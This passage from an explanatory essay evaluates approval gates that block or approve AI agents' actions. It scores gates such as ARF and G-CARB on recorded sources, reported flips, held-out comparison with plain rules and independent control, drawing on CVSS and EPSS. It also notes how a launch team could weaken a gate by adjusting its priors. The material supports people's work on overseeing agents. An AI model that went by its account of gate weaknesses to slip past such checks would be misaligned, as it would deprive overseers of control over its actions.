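| Reported flips | The vendor tried plausible priors and losses and reports which ones change the decision | The vendor shows results for one setting only |
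| Returning outcomes | Recorded outcomes, including audits of blocked actions, can change the parameters | Staff collect logs, but nothing in them could alter a number |
| Better than a plain rule | Total loss on held-out cases is lower than with a simple threshold or checklist | The vendor compares the gate only with having no gate |
| Independent control | Someone who gains nothing from a launch can change the numbers | Only the team that wants to launch can change them |

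A constant can pass the first test without coming from data. The severity boundaries in CVSS version 4 rest on five people's opinions. FIRST states this, so readers can decide how much to trust the boundaries, which they can't do for the 15th power in version 3.

The countable event should also match the decision. The first version of EPSS predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. Its users objected that they had to decide what to fix in the next round of updates, so later versions predict exploitation in the next 30 days. A gate that predicts whether a customer will ever complain about an action also predicts a countable event, but that prediction may not help decide whether to block the action now.

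Trying alternatives can make a hand-set choice much less worrying. Jacobs and colleagues tried training EPSS on six months, one year, two years and three years of history. One year was only slightly better than the others, so choosing two years instead would have made little difference.

The most direct test of whether the formula improves decisions is to compare the gate with a plain rule on the cases where they disagree. Suppose a gate and the rule "block deletions in production" disagree on 60 of 10,000 held-out actions. The gate blocks 50 that the rule approves, one of which is harmful, and approves 10 safe ones that the rule blocks. At a loss ratio of 100, where one missed harm counts as much as 100 needless blocks, the gate is ahead by 100 − 49 + 10, or 61 needless blocks. If that one harmful action had been safe, the rule would have been ahead by 40. Because the result depends on a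 single action, the company needs more cases before it can conclude that the gate is better.

The tests are not equally important for every gate, so counting passes would be a mistake. EPSS fails the test of reproducible output, but makes up for it with outcomes that anyone can collect. A release gate for rare catastrophes can't get such outcomes, so its recorded sources, reported flips and independent control matter much more.

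### The tests applied to three gates

The table applies the first six tests to ARF, to the research gate for agents that act on stored information, and to G-CARB, which sets its threshold from a harm budget.

| Test | ARF | Stored-information gate | G-CARB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded sources | Fails for nearly all constants | Mostly passes; researchers fitted most loss weights to simulated cases | Passes, except that someone must choose the budget |
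| Reproducible output | Fails; the sample losses do not match the defaults | Requires the simulated cases | Requires the recorded episodes |
| Countable event | Partly passes; human overrides also count as outcomes | Passes | Passes |
| Reported flips | Fails | Passes for the loss limit | Passes for the budget |
| Returning outcomes | Partly passes; failure rates update but losses do not | Partly passes; researchers recalibrated it for a second environment | Partly passes; needs new episodes run without the gate |
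| Better than a plain rule | No published comparison | Much better than no gate, which is a weaker test | Only slightly better than choosing earlier steps at random |

The two research gates have an advantage because their designers worked in test environments that record every harm. A company that installs either gate would have to collect data on its own outcomes before relying on these results. ARF could improve its results without changing its engine by publishing its calibration diagnostics, correcting its sample decisions and naming the experts behind its priors.

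Independent control depends on the organisation that runs the gate, so a reviewer can't judge it from the software alone. ARF lets enterprise customers override its defaults, and a customer might give that power either to a risk officer or to the manager whose project the gate is holding up.

### When a declared guess is good enough

Hand-set numbers still have some value. Every gate contains them, since even a bare threshold implies a loss ratio. The alternative to an undocumented constant is often a hand-set number that is labeled as a guess.

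A declared guess is reasonable when the decision hardly depends on it. In the earlier example, where a database change has passed a test and the loss ratio is 100, the gate approves the change for any prior below 9.1%. A guess of 1% is therefore good enough, even if the true figure is several times higher.

A guess is also reasonable when observed outcomes will soon outweigh it. Suppose a designer guesses Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, for a failure that happens 5% of the time. After 400 approved actions with 20 failures, the estimate is 21/410, or 5.1%. The initial error did little damage if the failures were easy to undo, such as bad edits to a document with a saved history. For a rare and irreversible harm, the estimate would depend mostly on the guess for years.

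The label should show how much depends on the number and when to stop using it. For the loss ratio in the database example, it could read: "100. Guessed by the platform lead on 5 December 2026 without asking customers. If the prior is 5%, the decision changes above 190. Review by 1 March or after the first harmful change." The number itself should also look like a guess, so 100 is better than 97.3, which many people would assume came from data.

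Labels get lost when someone copies a number into another system. Designers can reduce this problem by storing the label with the constant and having the software reject a guess after its review date. They can also print, next to each decision, the smallest change in an assumption that would reverse it, so that a reviewer who sees "approve, but block if harm is twice as bad as assumed" knows the case deserves attention.

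A plain rule is sometimes better than the formula, such as when the two always give the same answer. With the auto mode classifier described at the start, a wide range of loss ratios all lead to blocking whatever it flags. A designer who is confident that the true ratio lies in that range can write that rule and leave out the prior and the loss ratio.

A plain rule is also better when the decision depends entirely on a guess that nobody can defend or test. If two reasonable priors for the loss of a company's backups lead to opposite decisions, the company can forbid its agents to delete backups. The rule still reflects a judgement about losses, but nobody will mistake it for a measurement, and a team under pressure to launch can't get around it by adjusting a prior.

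Rules can handle more complicated choices too. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and developed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It replaces the score with a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions determine how urgently to deal with a flaw.

Simple rules need testing as much as formulas do, even when they come from an authoritative source. In the EPSS comparison, picking the flaws included in Metasploit predicted the next month's attacks better than picking those on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. The Metasploit rule covered more than twice as many of the attacked flaws, and a larger share of the flaws it picked were attacked.
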